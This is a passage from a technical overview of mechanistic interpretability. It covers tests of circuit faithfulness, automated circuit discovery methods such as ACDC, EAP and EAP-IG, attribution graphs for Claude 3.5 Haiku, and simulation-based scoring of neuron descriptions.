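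### Three tests of the circuit

The experiments so far tested the heads one class at a time. To test the circuit as a whole, Wang and colleagues mean-ablated each head at every position where the circuit does not use it. Let $F(C)$ be the average logit difference with only circuit $C$ working, and $F(M)$ the average for the whole model.

**Faithfulness** compares the two:

$$|F(M)-F(C)|$$

The gap was 0.46, or 13% of the model's 3.56, so the circuit alone achieved 87% of the model's performance.

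A faithful circuit can still leave out important parts, such as a second mechanism that could do the task by itself. We can detect this omission by disabling the known mechanism in both the model and the circuit, because the model will still do the task when the circuit no longer can.

**Completeness** therefore requires the circuit and the model to stay similar after the same heads are removed from both. For every set $K$ of heads in the circuit, this gap should be small:

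$$|F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)|$$

A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million such sets, too many to test. Wang and colleagues found small gaps when they tried random sets and whole classes of heads. They then searched for bad cases by building up sets one head at a time, and found gaps as large as 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. One of these sets consisted of two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head. The worst sets mixed classes like this, which made it hard to tell what the explanation was missing.

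**Minimality** checks that the circuit contains no unnecessary heads. For every head $v$, there should be some set $K$ of other heads in the circuit for which removing $v$ as well makes a clear difference:

$$|F(C\setminus (K\cup\{v\}))-F(C\setminus K)|$$

The set $K$ is needed because removing a head may have no visible effect while its substitutes are working. For example, the circuit's logit difference was 1.90 with the other two duplicate-token heads removed, and removing head 0.1 as well reduced it to 0.60. Every head changed the result by at least 1% of the model's logit difference, but some barely passed, such as backup head 9.0, whose removal changed it only from 0.45 to 0.41. The test is fairly lenient, since a head passes if any one choice of $K$ produces a large enough change.

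A simpler circuit of 13 heads, which leaves out the backup and negative name movers and the three fuzzy heads, shows why faithfulness isn't enough. Its average was within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than that of the 26-head circuit, but removing random sets of heads and whole classes of heads was enough to show that it was incomplete. The search for bad cases found similarly large gaps between each circuit and the full model. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues write in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) that researchers seldom use the completeness test because it is complicated and takes a lot of computation.

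Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a failure. If the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John gives the drink. The model then rated "John" as more likely than "Mary" in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4%, so adding a sentence was not enough to cause the errors. They acknowledge that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

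### Five other circuits explained by hand

Haklay and colleagues later used this explanation and five others as answer keys for their agent.

In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) gave GPT-2 short prompts like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which should continue with a number above 32. Their circuit has seven attention heads and the last four MLP layers. The heads attend to the start year and pass it on. The last three MLP layers then raise the probability of later years, and the MLP layer before them works mostly through those three. The model kept 89.5% of its performance when only the circuit's paths received the original prompt and everything else received a prompt with a start year ending in 01. The model also used the circuit when it shouldn't have, predicting a later year even when the prompt gave the year a war ended and needed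 the year it started.

García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024), in *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?*, studied how GPT-2 small continues text such as "The Cane Knee Lender (CK". They separately changed the current word, the earlier words and the letters already written, and found eight attention heads in three groups. Four heads, called *letter movers*, attend to the initial of the current word and copy it. Three others pass information from each word's initial to the next word's initial, and one more helps carry it to the acronym. The model did as well as usual when they ablated every other head.

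Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, asked the larger GPT-2 Medium for the colour of one of three objects in a list. The model always named one of the three colours but was right only 49.6% of the time. Duplicate-token and induction heads detect that the object in the question appeared earlier, *content gatherers* collect information about which object the question concerns, and *mover heads* copy a colour. Preventing the content gatherers from attending to the question lowered accuracy to 35%, about the same as guessing among the three colours at random. Doing the same to randomly chosen heads had almost no effect. Many of the heads also help GPT-2 Medium choose the right name.

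In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) studied entity tracking in Llama-7B, a model from Meta. Their prompts list the contents of seven boxes and ask what is in one of them. They found a circuit of 72 heads that was right 66% of the time, the same as the full model. To find the heads' roles, they used prompts that separated the effects of the object, the box's label and the object's position in the list. *Position detectors* and *position transmitters* pass on where the right object is, and *value fetchers* retrieve it. A fourth group did not respond clearly to changes in the object, label or position. The researchers called these heads *structure readers* because they attend mostly to words in their own part of the list.

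Tigges and colleagues repeated the analysis of the Mary and John task in Pythia-160M. They counted a head as part of the circuit only if it scored above 10% on a test of its supposed function and ablating it lowered the logit difference. The circuit had name movers, S-inhibition heads and induction heads, but unlike GPT-2 small's, it had no duplicate-token heads. It also had *copy suppression heads*, which lower the logits of words that appeared earlier in the text and already seem likely to come next. In GPT-2 small, these heads lower the logit of the right name, but in Pythia-160M they help overall by lowering the logit of the wrong one. Some heads gained or lost their roles during training, but the algorithm stayed much the same.

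The table shows the versions that Haklay and colleagues used.

| Task | Model | Components | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | GPT-2 small | 18 heads | 6 |
| Indirect objects | Pythia-160M | 14 heads | 7 |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 small | 8 heads, 4 MLP layers | 2 |
| Acronyms | GPT-2 small | 8 heads | 3 |
| Coloured objects | GPT-2 Medium | 27 heads | 3 |
| Entity tracking | Llama-7B | 64 heads | 4 |

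Some of the counts differ from the original papers. For example, Haklay and colleagues left out the eight backup name movers.

### The work that needed a person

A program can run path patching over the whole model to score each head, but the researchers still had to decide how many heads to keep. Wang and colleagues kept eight backup name movers, with a cut-off at a 2% effect, and describe this choice as arbitrary. Prakash and colleagues found no clear threshold either. They started with 90 heads and dropped those that contributed less than 1% to the circuit's performance.

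Designing prompts also took a lot of work. The two prompts in a patching experiment have to line up token by token. For the acronym task, García-Carrasco and colleagues began with 6,775 nouns and could use only 381, because the rest did not split into tokens in the required way. Hanna and colleagues had to exclude years that GPT-2 normally treats as a single token. In the Mary and John task, researchers first had to suspect that the heads might be sending two signals, one for the name and one for its position, and then needed six sets of sentences to separate them.

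Wang and colleagues relied on their own interpretation of the results to group and name the heads. They separated duplicate-token heads from induction heads by looking at their attention patterns, and put the fuzzy heads in the same classes despite their weaker patterns. The label "backup name mover" covers heads that behaved quite differently from one another before the ablation. They had also planned to examine the weights of the duplicate-token and induction heads more closely, but ran out of time.

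## Finding the components automatically

Wang and colleagues traced their circuit backwards from the output, with a new round of path patching for each group of heads. The patching is mechanical, so a program can do it. Conmy and colleagues wrote one called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). A person still has to choose the behaviour, the prompts, the measure of success and the kind of component to study. ACDC then searches for the connections that matter to that behaviour.

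### Removing one edge at a time

ACDC treats the model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLP layers, with an edge from every component to every later one. It removes an edge by path patching with a counterfactual prompt.

The program then checks how much the model's predictions have changed. If $P$ gives the full model's probabilities for the next token and $Q$ gives those of the reduced graph, their KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence is

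$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_t P(t)\log\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

It is zero if the two distributions are the same and grows as they move apart. The search works as follows:

1. Start with the full graph, at the output.
2. Pick an edge into the current node and remove it temporarily.
3. If the divergence from the full model rises by less than a threshold $\tau$, remove the edge permanently. Otherwise, put it back.
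4. After testing all the edges into a node, move to the next node back.

On the greater-than task, ACDC kept 68 of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,000 edges. All 68 belonged to the circuit that researchers had found by hand, and they covered all five of its component types. However, Conmy and colleagues counted 262 edges in that circuit, so ACDC found only about a quarter of them.

ACDC's results depend heavily on the measure it uses. Conmy and colleagues scored how well it separated the edges of the hand-made circuit from all others across many thresholds, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is about chance. For greater-than, the score was 0.853 with KL divergence but only 0.461 with the difference in probability between right and wrong years. The run that found the 68 edges used the probability difference, so it was a good result from a setting that did badly overall.

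For the Mary and John task, ACDC found nine heads in eight minutes on one GPU, and all nine belong to the published 26-head circuit. It missed the negative name movers. Lowering the threshold from 0.0575 to 0.00398 recovered them, but the search then kept 443 edges, some from heads outside that circuit. When the search was set to maximize the logit difference, it missed the negative name movers at every threshold, because removing them improves the score.

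ACDC also has trouble with components that can stand in for each other. Suppose two heads send signals $x$ and $y$, each 0 or 1, to an MLP layer that computes

$$1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x-y)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so the result is 1 if either signal is 1. If both are 1 and the search sets $x$ to 0, the result stays at 1 and the search discards the edge carrying $x$. Setting $y$ to 0 now changes the result, so the search keeps the edge carrying $y$, and the circuit contains whichever head the search tested last.

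Each test takes one forward pass, a run of the model on the prompts. Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, counted 4,383 passes for greater-than and 11,918 for the Mary and John task. Both counts are below 32,000 because ACDC doesn't test the inputs of a component it has already cut off. Larger models have many more edges, and each pass takes more compute.

### Estimating every effect from one gradient

*Attribution patching*, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2023, estimates the effects instead of measuring them. Let $a$ be a component's output and $M(a)$ the measure of the model's answer, such as the logit difference. Activation patching changes $a$ from its clean value to its corrupted value, the one from the counterfactual prompt. For a small change, we can approximate $M$ by a straight line:

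$$M(a_{\text{corrupt}}) \approx M(a_{\text{clean}}) + (a_{\text{corrupt}}-a_{\text{clean}})\cdot\nabla M(a_{\text{clean}})$$

The gradient $\nabla M$ contains the slope of $M$ in each direction of $a$. Subtracting $M(a_{\text{clean}})$ from both sides gives the estimated effect of the patch:

$$\text{effect} \approx (a_{\text{corrupt}}-a_{\text{clean}})\cdot\nabla M(a_{\text{clean}})$$

One forward pass on each of the two prompts gives the activations of all components. One backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients during training, gives all the slopes. The method therefore takes three passes, however many components there are.

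*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) applied this to edges. The method, called *edge attribution patching* (EAP), scores an edge from $u$ to $v$ by multiplying the change in $u$'s output by the gradient at $v$'s input, then keeps the edges with the largest scores. On two of three tasks, the circuits EAP found matched the hand-made ones better than ACDC's did.

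The estimates were poor. In a small model that completes Python documentation, they explained only 27% of the variance in the effects that activation patching measured ($R^2 = 0.27$), and they tended to be about twice as large as those effects. A method can still rank edges fairly well when it misjudges the sizes of their effects. The hand-made circuits are also an imperfect standard for comparison, as Syed and colleagues acknowledge. They recommend using EAP to discard most edges and then running ACDC on the rest, which worked better than EAP alone.

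### When the gradient is zero

The straight-line approximation fails badly if a component's effect has levelled off. Suppose the output $a$ is a single number and $M(a)=\min(a, 2.5)$. The clean value is 4 and the corrupted value is 0, so patching lowers $M$ from 2.5 to 0, an effect of −2.5. At $a=4$ the function is flat and its gradient is 0, so attribution patching gives

$$(0-4)\times 0 = 0$$

The component looks irrelevant even though the whole answer depends on it. Taking the gradient at the corrupted value would give the opposite error, because the slope there is 1 and the estimate would be −4.

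*Integrated gradients*, a method that researchers first used to score the inputs of a network, averages the gradient along the path between the two values. With five steps, the points and their gradients are:

| Value of $a$ | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The average gradient is 0.6, so the estimate is $-4\times 0.6=-2.4$, close to the true −2.5. With 100 steps, it would be −2.48.

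Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, combined this idea with EAP. Their method, EAP-IG, blends the two prompts' token embeddings and runs the model on each blend. Let $z$ and $z'$ be the clean and corrupted embeddings, $h_u$ and $h_u'$ the outputs of component $u$ on the two prompts, and $x_v$ the input to component $v$. The score of an edge is

$$(h_u'-h_u)\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial L\left(z'+\tfrac{k}{m}(z-z')\right)}{\partial x_v}$$

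Here $L$ is a loss, such as the negative of the logit difference. Hanna and colleagues used $m=5$, so the method takes about five times as many gradient computations as EAP. The method also makes it possible to use KL divergence as the loss. On the clean prompt, the reduced graph and the model still agree, so KL divergence is at its minimum and its gradient is zero. Plain EAP would therefore give every edge a score of zero.

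Blending the prompts changes all the components at once, so the result no longer estimates the effect of patching one edge alone. Hanna and colleagues found that EAP-IG's total error was not consistently lower than EAP's. However, its scores correlated better with the measured effects (above 0.8 on all six tasks), and it was better at identifying the few dozen most important edges.

Changing everything together can even help. In the example with two interchangeable heads, patching either one has no effect, and the gradient at the clean values is zero for both. If both signals rise from 0 to 1 together, the gradient with respect to each is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. Averaging over the whole path gives each head half the credit, which is arguably a better description than activation patching gives.

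Hanna and colleagues judged the circuits by faithfulness, since a circuit can contain most of the right components and still not do the task. On subject–verb agreement, EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges. EAP had scored the edge from the token embeddings to the first MLP layer too low, and many of the heads it chose were left without input. EAP-IG avoided this problem. On the Mary and John task, though, both methods levelled off at about 60% of the model's performance when they used the logit difference, while circuits based on activation patching soon exceeded 80%.

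Similar circuits can also behave differently, so node overlap alone cannot predict how well each circuit works on the other's task. The circuits for naming a capital's country and for naming an object's category had a node overlap of 0.58, meaning that 58% of their combined nodes were in both. The category circuit achieved a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit achieved only 0.2 on the category task.

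### Better estimates

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced most of the error to the non-linear response of the layers after the patched component. If $\delta$ is the change in the component's output and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $M$, the error is

$$\frac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top}H\delta + \text{a smaller remainder}$$

The first term measures how much $M$ curves along the direction of the patch, and it takes only one extra backward pass to compute. Dividing its size by the size of the original estimate gives a reliability score. A score near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate.

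Attribution patching underestimated the effect of head 4.11 of GPT-2 small, one of the previous-token heads in the Mary and John circuit, by a factor of 4.4. The head ranked seventh among the heads by activation patching but 27th by attribution patching. Its reliability score was 1.32, well above the cut-off of 0.3, and the correction moved it up to 12th.

Zhang and Wang measured the average error for the five most important components as a percentage of the range of true effects. On the Mary and John task in GPT-2, the correction reduced the error from 18.07% to 12.00%, and splitting the patch into five small steps reduced it to 2.97%. On the same task in Pythia-410M, the single-step correction raised the error from 22.34% to 47.48%, while five steps lowered it to 18.03%. On factual recall in Google's Gemma-2 9B, the method only reduced the error from 60.82% to 56.93%.

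The correction would also fail in the earlier example, because the function is flat around $a=4$ and its curvature there is zero. Only smaller steps would reach the part that slopes.

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) changes the gradient using layer-wise relevance propagation, a technique that passes the output score back through the network and divides it among the components at each layer. The backward pass treats some quantities as constants, such as the attention weights and the scale that a layer norm divides by. This removes much of the noise and takes no more computation than attribution patching. For the MLP layers of GPT-2 Large on the Mary and John task, RelP's correlation with activation patching was 0.956, compared with 0.006 for attribution patching.

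The improvement was largest for MLP layers and the residual stream. Treating attention weights as constants would give no credit to a head that works only by changing where later heads attend. The S-inhibition heads largely work this way.

### Learning which edges to keep

The methods so far mostly score edges one at a time. *Mask learning* adjusts all of them together. It gives each edge or component a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 and passes on a mixture:

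$$\hat{a}=\lambda\,a_{\text{clean}}+(1-\lambda)\,a_{\text{corrupt}}$$

The model's weights stay fixed, and training changes only the values of $\lambda$. The objective rewards predictions close to the full model's and penalizes keeping too many edges. Rounding each $\lambda$ to 0 or 1 at the end gives the circuit.

A flexible search like this might construct a circuit that the model doesn't have. Conmy and colleagues tested for this by shuffling the weights of a model until it could no longer do the task. An earlier mask method, subnetwork probing, could still find subgraphs that partly imitated the original model, so it seemed somewhat more prone to this error than ACDC.

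Bian, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *IBCircuit*, replaced the corrupted activations with random noise that has the same mean and variance as the component's normal output. Their objective follows the information bottleneck principle, which looks for the smallest amount of information that still predicts the result. The circuit should share as much information as possible with the model's output and as little as possible with the rest of the network. Neither quantity is practical to compute exactly, so training minimizes

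$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{model}\,\|\,\text{circuit})+\beta\,I_{\max}$$

where $I_{\max}$ is an upper limit on the information that passes through the mask. A larger $\beta$ makes the circuit smaller but less faithful.

This search doesn't require anyone to write counterfactual prompts, which saves a lot of work. However, the noise removes everything a component contributes, whereas patching preserves whatever the clean and counterfactual prompts have in common. The resulting circuit may therefore include parts that have little to do with choosing between "Mary" and "John".

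When selecting whole heads, IBCircuit recovered the hand-made Mary and John circuit better than ACDC but did worse on greater-than. Bian and colleagues suggest that greater-than is harder for the method because many different years are correct. When selecting edges, IBCircuit beat ACDC and EAP on both tasks. Bian and colleagues also tried it on GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and about 2.2 million edges. With 30,000 to 70,000 edges left, its circuits had a higher logit difference than EAP's.

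### Comparing the methods

Most of these studies used different tasks and measures, so their results are hard to compare. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a shared benchmark with fixed counterfactual prompts. Its four tasks are the Mary and John task, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. The models range from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B.

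For a circuit $C$ in a model $N$, with $m$ as the logit difference and $\varnothing$ as the model with every component ablated, the benchmark defines faithfulness as

$$f(C)=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(N)-m(\varnothing)}$$

A method usually produces a ranking of edges, so the number of edges to keep is arbitrary. Mueller and colleagues therefore measure faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. If $C_k$ is the circuit that keeps a fraction $k$ of the edges, the two scores are

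$$\mathrm{CPR}=\int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk \qquad\qquad \mathrm{CMD}=\int_0^1 |1-f(C_k)|\,dk$$

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher for circuits that do the task better. The integrated circuit–model distance (CMD) measures how far a circuit's behavior is from the full model's, so lower values are better. Suppose a circuit leaves out the negative name movers and reaches a faithfulness of 1.2. This raises both CPR and CMD, because the circuit does the task better than the model it is supposed to explain.

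The table gives CMD on the Mary and John task, except in the last column. That column shows how well each method separated a known circuit's edges from the others in a separate model, which Mueller and colleagues trained to contain that circuit. A perfect score there is 1. A dash means the method needed too much compute to run.

| Method | GPT-2 small | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Gemma-2 2B | Llama-3.1 8B | Known circuit |
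|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Activation patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – | 0.28 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.71 |
| Mask learning | 0.03 | 0.03 | – | – | 0.74 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.30 |

EAP-IG did best on average across the tasks. Its lead over EAP was often small, and EAP did slightly better on the hardest science questions, with a CMD of 0.18 against 0.22 (lower is better). Methods that selected whole components did poorly because including a component counts as including all of its outgoing edges.

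Activation patching did badly outside GPT-2, even though it measures the effects that EAP and EAP-IG only estimate. Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples because it was slow, which may partly explain the poor results. It also tests each edge separately, and those individual effects may not predict the effect of removing thousands of edges together.

The benchmark is less informative about very small circuits. Both scores integrate over the fraction of edges on a linear scale, so circuits with up to 2% of the edges cover only 2% of the range. Yet those are the circuits a person might hope to understand. Hanna and colleagues, for example, looked for circuits with 1 to 2% of the edges that kept at least 85% of the model's performance.

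Researchers later competed on the benchmark in a shared task. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable contributions both worked particularly well.

### A search that carries over to new tasks

All of these methods start again from nothing for each task. Khadka used reinforcement learning to train a single program, called a policy, to search for circuits in GPT-2 small. EAP-IG first reduces the graph to its 3,000 highest-scoring edges. At each step, the policy can remove 1, 3, 10 or 30 of them, remove all the remaining edges out of one component, or stop. It then sees how faithful the remaining circuit is. The reward is the change in

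$$w\left(1-\frac{k}{K}\right)-\lambda\max(0,\tau-f)$$

Here $k$ is the number of edges left, $K$ is 3,000, $f$ is faithfulness and $\tau$ is now the target faithfulness. The weights $w$ and $\lambda$ make the penalty for missing the target much larger than the penalty for keeping extra edges.

Khadka trained the policy on four versions each of the Mary and John, greater-than and Python documentation tasks, then tested it on seven new ones. Without further training, it found a circuit for choosing "he" or "she" that had a faithfulness of 0.997 and included all seven components that earlier researchers had named. On a simple logic task, its circuit had a faithfulness of only 0.826 with 1,175 edges. Brief extra training raised faithfulness to 0.92 and cut the circuit to 290 edges. Policies trained from scratch on each new task for more than twice as long kept 1.3 to 3.3 times as many edges,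 so some of the skill seems to carry over.

A circuit of the same size built from the top-scoring EAP-IG edges would leave out between 30 and 50% of the edges the policy kept. Deleting those edges from the policy's circuit made it less faithful on nine of ten tasks.

It is less convincing as a practical tool. The table compares the methods at a target faithfulness of 0.9. EAP-IG needs no further forward passes after scoring the edges.

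| Task | ACDC: edges | ACDC: passes | EAP-IG: edges | Policy: edges | Policy: passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | 211 | 11,918 | 1,000 | 1,123 | 2,528 |
| Greater-than | 84 | 4,383 | 100 | 464 | 2,529 |
| Simple logic task | 108 | 7,682 | over 3,000 | 290 | 2,446 |

ACDC found the smallest circuit on nine of the ten tasks, but on the tenth, naming a country's capital, it never got above 0.72. Training the policy took about 600,000 passes. Across the ten tasks, the policy used roughly 5,800 fewer passes per task than ACDC, so it would take about 100 tasks to save as many passes as the training used. The extra training for a new task takes about 40,000 passes, more than ACDC needs for its whole search.

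### What the search returns

Each of these searches produces a list of edges or components, usually with a score for each. For the greater-than task, ACDC returned a path from the first MLP layer through several middle-layer heads to the last MLP layers. The list does not show what any of these parts does; researchers learned that from further experiments. Khadka says that the policy automates only the search, not the interpretation.

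Conmy and colleagues describe an early project that used ACDC to study how GPT-2 small continues "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't" with "he". The search showed that an MLP layer at the word "is" was very important, which is not obvious from the sentence. The researchers went back to examining attention patterns and patching individual paths to work out how the information about Dave reached that layer and what happened to it next.

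The list of components sometimes omits a distinction that an explanation would need. Researchers working by hand had found that head 1.4 in the model that completes Python documentation does two jobs, at different positions in the text. ACDC also found the head, but its graph used one set of nodes for the head across all positions, so it did not separate the two jobs.

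## Attribution graphs and the automatic labelling of their parts

ACDC and its successors mostly treat a whole attention head or MLP layer as one unit, although each may do many unrelated things in different texts. An *attribution graph* divides the model into much smaller parts but describes only one prompt. Its nodes are features or neurons at particular positions in the text, and its weighted edges estimate how much each node contributed to the next and to the output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how to build one.

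In a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's 2024 model. One of their prompts is "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The output alone doesn't show whether the model first works out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalls the capital of Texas, or has memorized the whole answer.

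### A model with replaced MLP layers

MLP layers are hard to trace through because a feature is typically a combination of many neurons, each with its own non-linear function. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda point out in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that this can make circuits intractably large. One way around this is a *transcoder*, a separate network that learns to predict an MLP layer's output from its input, using many features of which only a few are active at once. A transcoder imitates the layer's computation, unlike most sparse dictionaries, which rewrite the layer's activations.

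Ameisen and colleagues use a *cross-layer transcoder*. Each feature takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Write $x^{\ell}$ for the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $a^{\ell}$ for the activations of that layer's features, and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ for the predicted MLP output. Then

$$a^{\ell}=\mathrm{JumpReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}\right) \qquad\qquad \hat{y}^{\ell}=\sum_{\ell'\le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

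JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it is above a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. Training makes $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ close to the true output and penalizes active features.

The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active at each token, and a normalized reconstruction error of 21.7%. Replacing a model's MLP layers with a transcoder gives a *replacement model*. For a smaller research model with 18 layers, the best replacement model had the same top prediction as the original on 50% of test tokens. The test set excluded tokens that the original model got wrong or predicted with high confidence.

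A model that disagrees with the original half the time explains it poorly, so Ameisen and colleagues correct it separately for each prompt. At every layer and position, they add whatever the transcoder missed as a fixed error term. They also hold the attention patterns and layer-norm scales at their values from the original run. The resulting *local replacement model* gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. It may still reach that output through different steps, because the error terms stay constant even if something earlier changes.

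### Edges, influence and pruning

With the attention patterns and scales fixed, the input to a feature is a weighted sum of the activations before it. The edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ is

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s\to t}$ adds up all the direct routes between them, through the residual stream and the fixed attention heads. Besides features, the graph has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the error terms and the most likely outputs.

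In an invented example, a feature that promotes the word "Austin" has a threshold of 1 and receives 2.0 from a "Texas" feature, 1.2 from a feature that promotes capitals in general, and 0.3 from an error term, for a total of 3.5. If we remove the "Texas" feature, the "Austin" feature stays active because 1.5 remains, but it switches off if we also remove the capitals feature, which leaves only 0.3.

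The full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so a program prunes it. It takes the absolute values of the edges and rescales the inputs to each node so that they add up to one. If $A$ now stands for the matrix of these shares, the influence of every node on every other along paths of any length is

$$B=A+A^2+A^3+\cdots=(I-A)^{-1}-I$$

In the example, the "Texas" feature supplies 57% of the input to the "Austin" feature (2.0 out of 3.5). If the "Austin" feature supplies half the input to the "Austin" logit, and a direct edge from "Texas" supplies another 10%, the total influence of "Texas" on the logit is $0.57\times0.5+0.10$, or about 39%.

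By default, the program keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the edges that account for about 98% of the remaining influence. This usually leaves a tenth of the nodes, but a pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

### From Dallas to Austin

To make the graph readable, researchers look at text in which each feature is active and at the tokens it promotes. They then group nodes with similar roles in the prompt being studied into *supernodes*. For example, Lindsey and colleagues put a feature for law and government in Texas in their "Texas" group, although law has little to do with the question. For a prompt about Michael Jordan, Ameisen and colleagues included a feature that is more active on the word "synergy" than on Jordan's name.

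In the Dallas graph, the "Dallas" group activates the "Texas" group, and the "capital" group activates a "say a capital" group. "Texas" and "say a capital" then both activate "say Austin". "Dallas" features also connect directly to "Austin" features. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model really reasons in two steps but also uses a shortcut.

They tested this in the original model by setting groups of features to negative multiples of their normal values. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. When they inhibited "say a capital", the model gave completions that were not capitals. When they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" features from a matching prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

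The swap is the strongest evidence for an intermediate step, because a memorized link from Dallas to Austin would not explain the new answer. Some of the other results are less informative because, as Ameisen and colleagues explain, an intervention is almost certain to confirm a direct edge between two features when attention patterns are fixed. The real tests are whether the effect continues through later steps and whether the output changes as expected.

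### What an attribution graph omits

Because the graph treats attention patterns as fixed, it shows what information moved between positions but not why the model attended where it did. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". The graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the prediction "Sally" but omits the induction mechanism that directed attention to the earlier one. In a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to a feature that is active after "(b)", but it does not show how the model selected 1945 as the correct answer.

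Error nodes cause another kind of gap, since they have no inputs and no interpretation. When the researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malware written in scrambled capitals, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace where the features behind the model's refusal came from.

The graph also contains only active features, so it leaves out suppressed features, which are sometimes the important ones. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, features for familiar people suppress features for being unable to answer. The researchers had to compare prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented person, Michael Batkin, to find this.

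Finally, the transcoder may compute the right values in a different way from the model. Cross-layer features simplify graphs by merging a chain of similar features into one. In a prompt about Copenhagen, this hid a chain in which "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features reinforced each other, which the original model may also have. Across 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the first. Changes to the local replacement model and to the original model had similar effects one layer later, but the effects differed more in later layers.

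Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say that when the method works, the overall picture is usually clear within one to two hours, though validation can take longer. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, estimate that fully annotating a graph takes one to two researcher-hours.

Graphs have become much easier to produce. Anthropic released an open-source library, *circuit-tracer*, which computes a graph, displays it in a browser and lets the user change features to test the graph. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (*Circuit-Tracer*, 2025) also made it available through the website Neuronpedia, where people can build and annotate graphs. Researchers from five organizations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, published replications and extensions there. Labelling is now the slow part. Ameisen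 and colleagues had tried some automatic grouping methods, but none could produce all the groupings they needed.

### Scoring a description by simulation

*Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (Bills and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) had already introduced a method for describing single neurons, in which a language model plays two roles. The *explainer* receives passages marked with a neuron's activations and writes a short description of the neuron. The *simulator* receives only the description and the text, and predicts the activation at each token. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations.

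For true activations $a_i$ with mean $\bar a$ and predictions $p_i$ with mean $\bar p$, the correlation is

$$r=\frac{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)(p_i-\bar p)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (p_i-\bar p)^2}}$$

The table shows how this would work for an invented neuron on six tokens.

| | The | capital | of | Texas | is | Austin | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True activation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 2 | |
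| Prediction from "the word Texas" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.97 |
| Prediction from "Texas and its cities" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0.81 |
| Prediction from "the word capital" | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |

With this method, researchers could compare thousands of descriptions without reading them. But the highest-scoring description here leaves out the neuron's weaker response to "Austin". The score also depends only on when the neuron is active, so a description could score perfectly and include nothing about how the neuron affects the answer.

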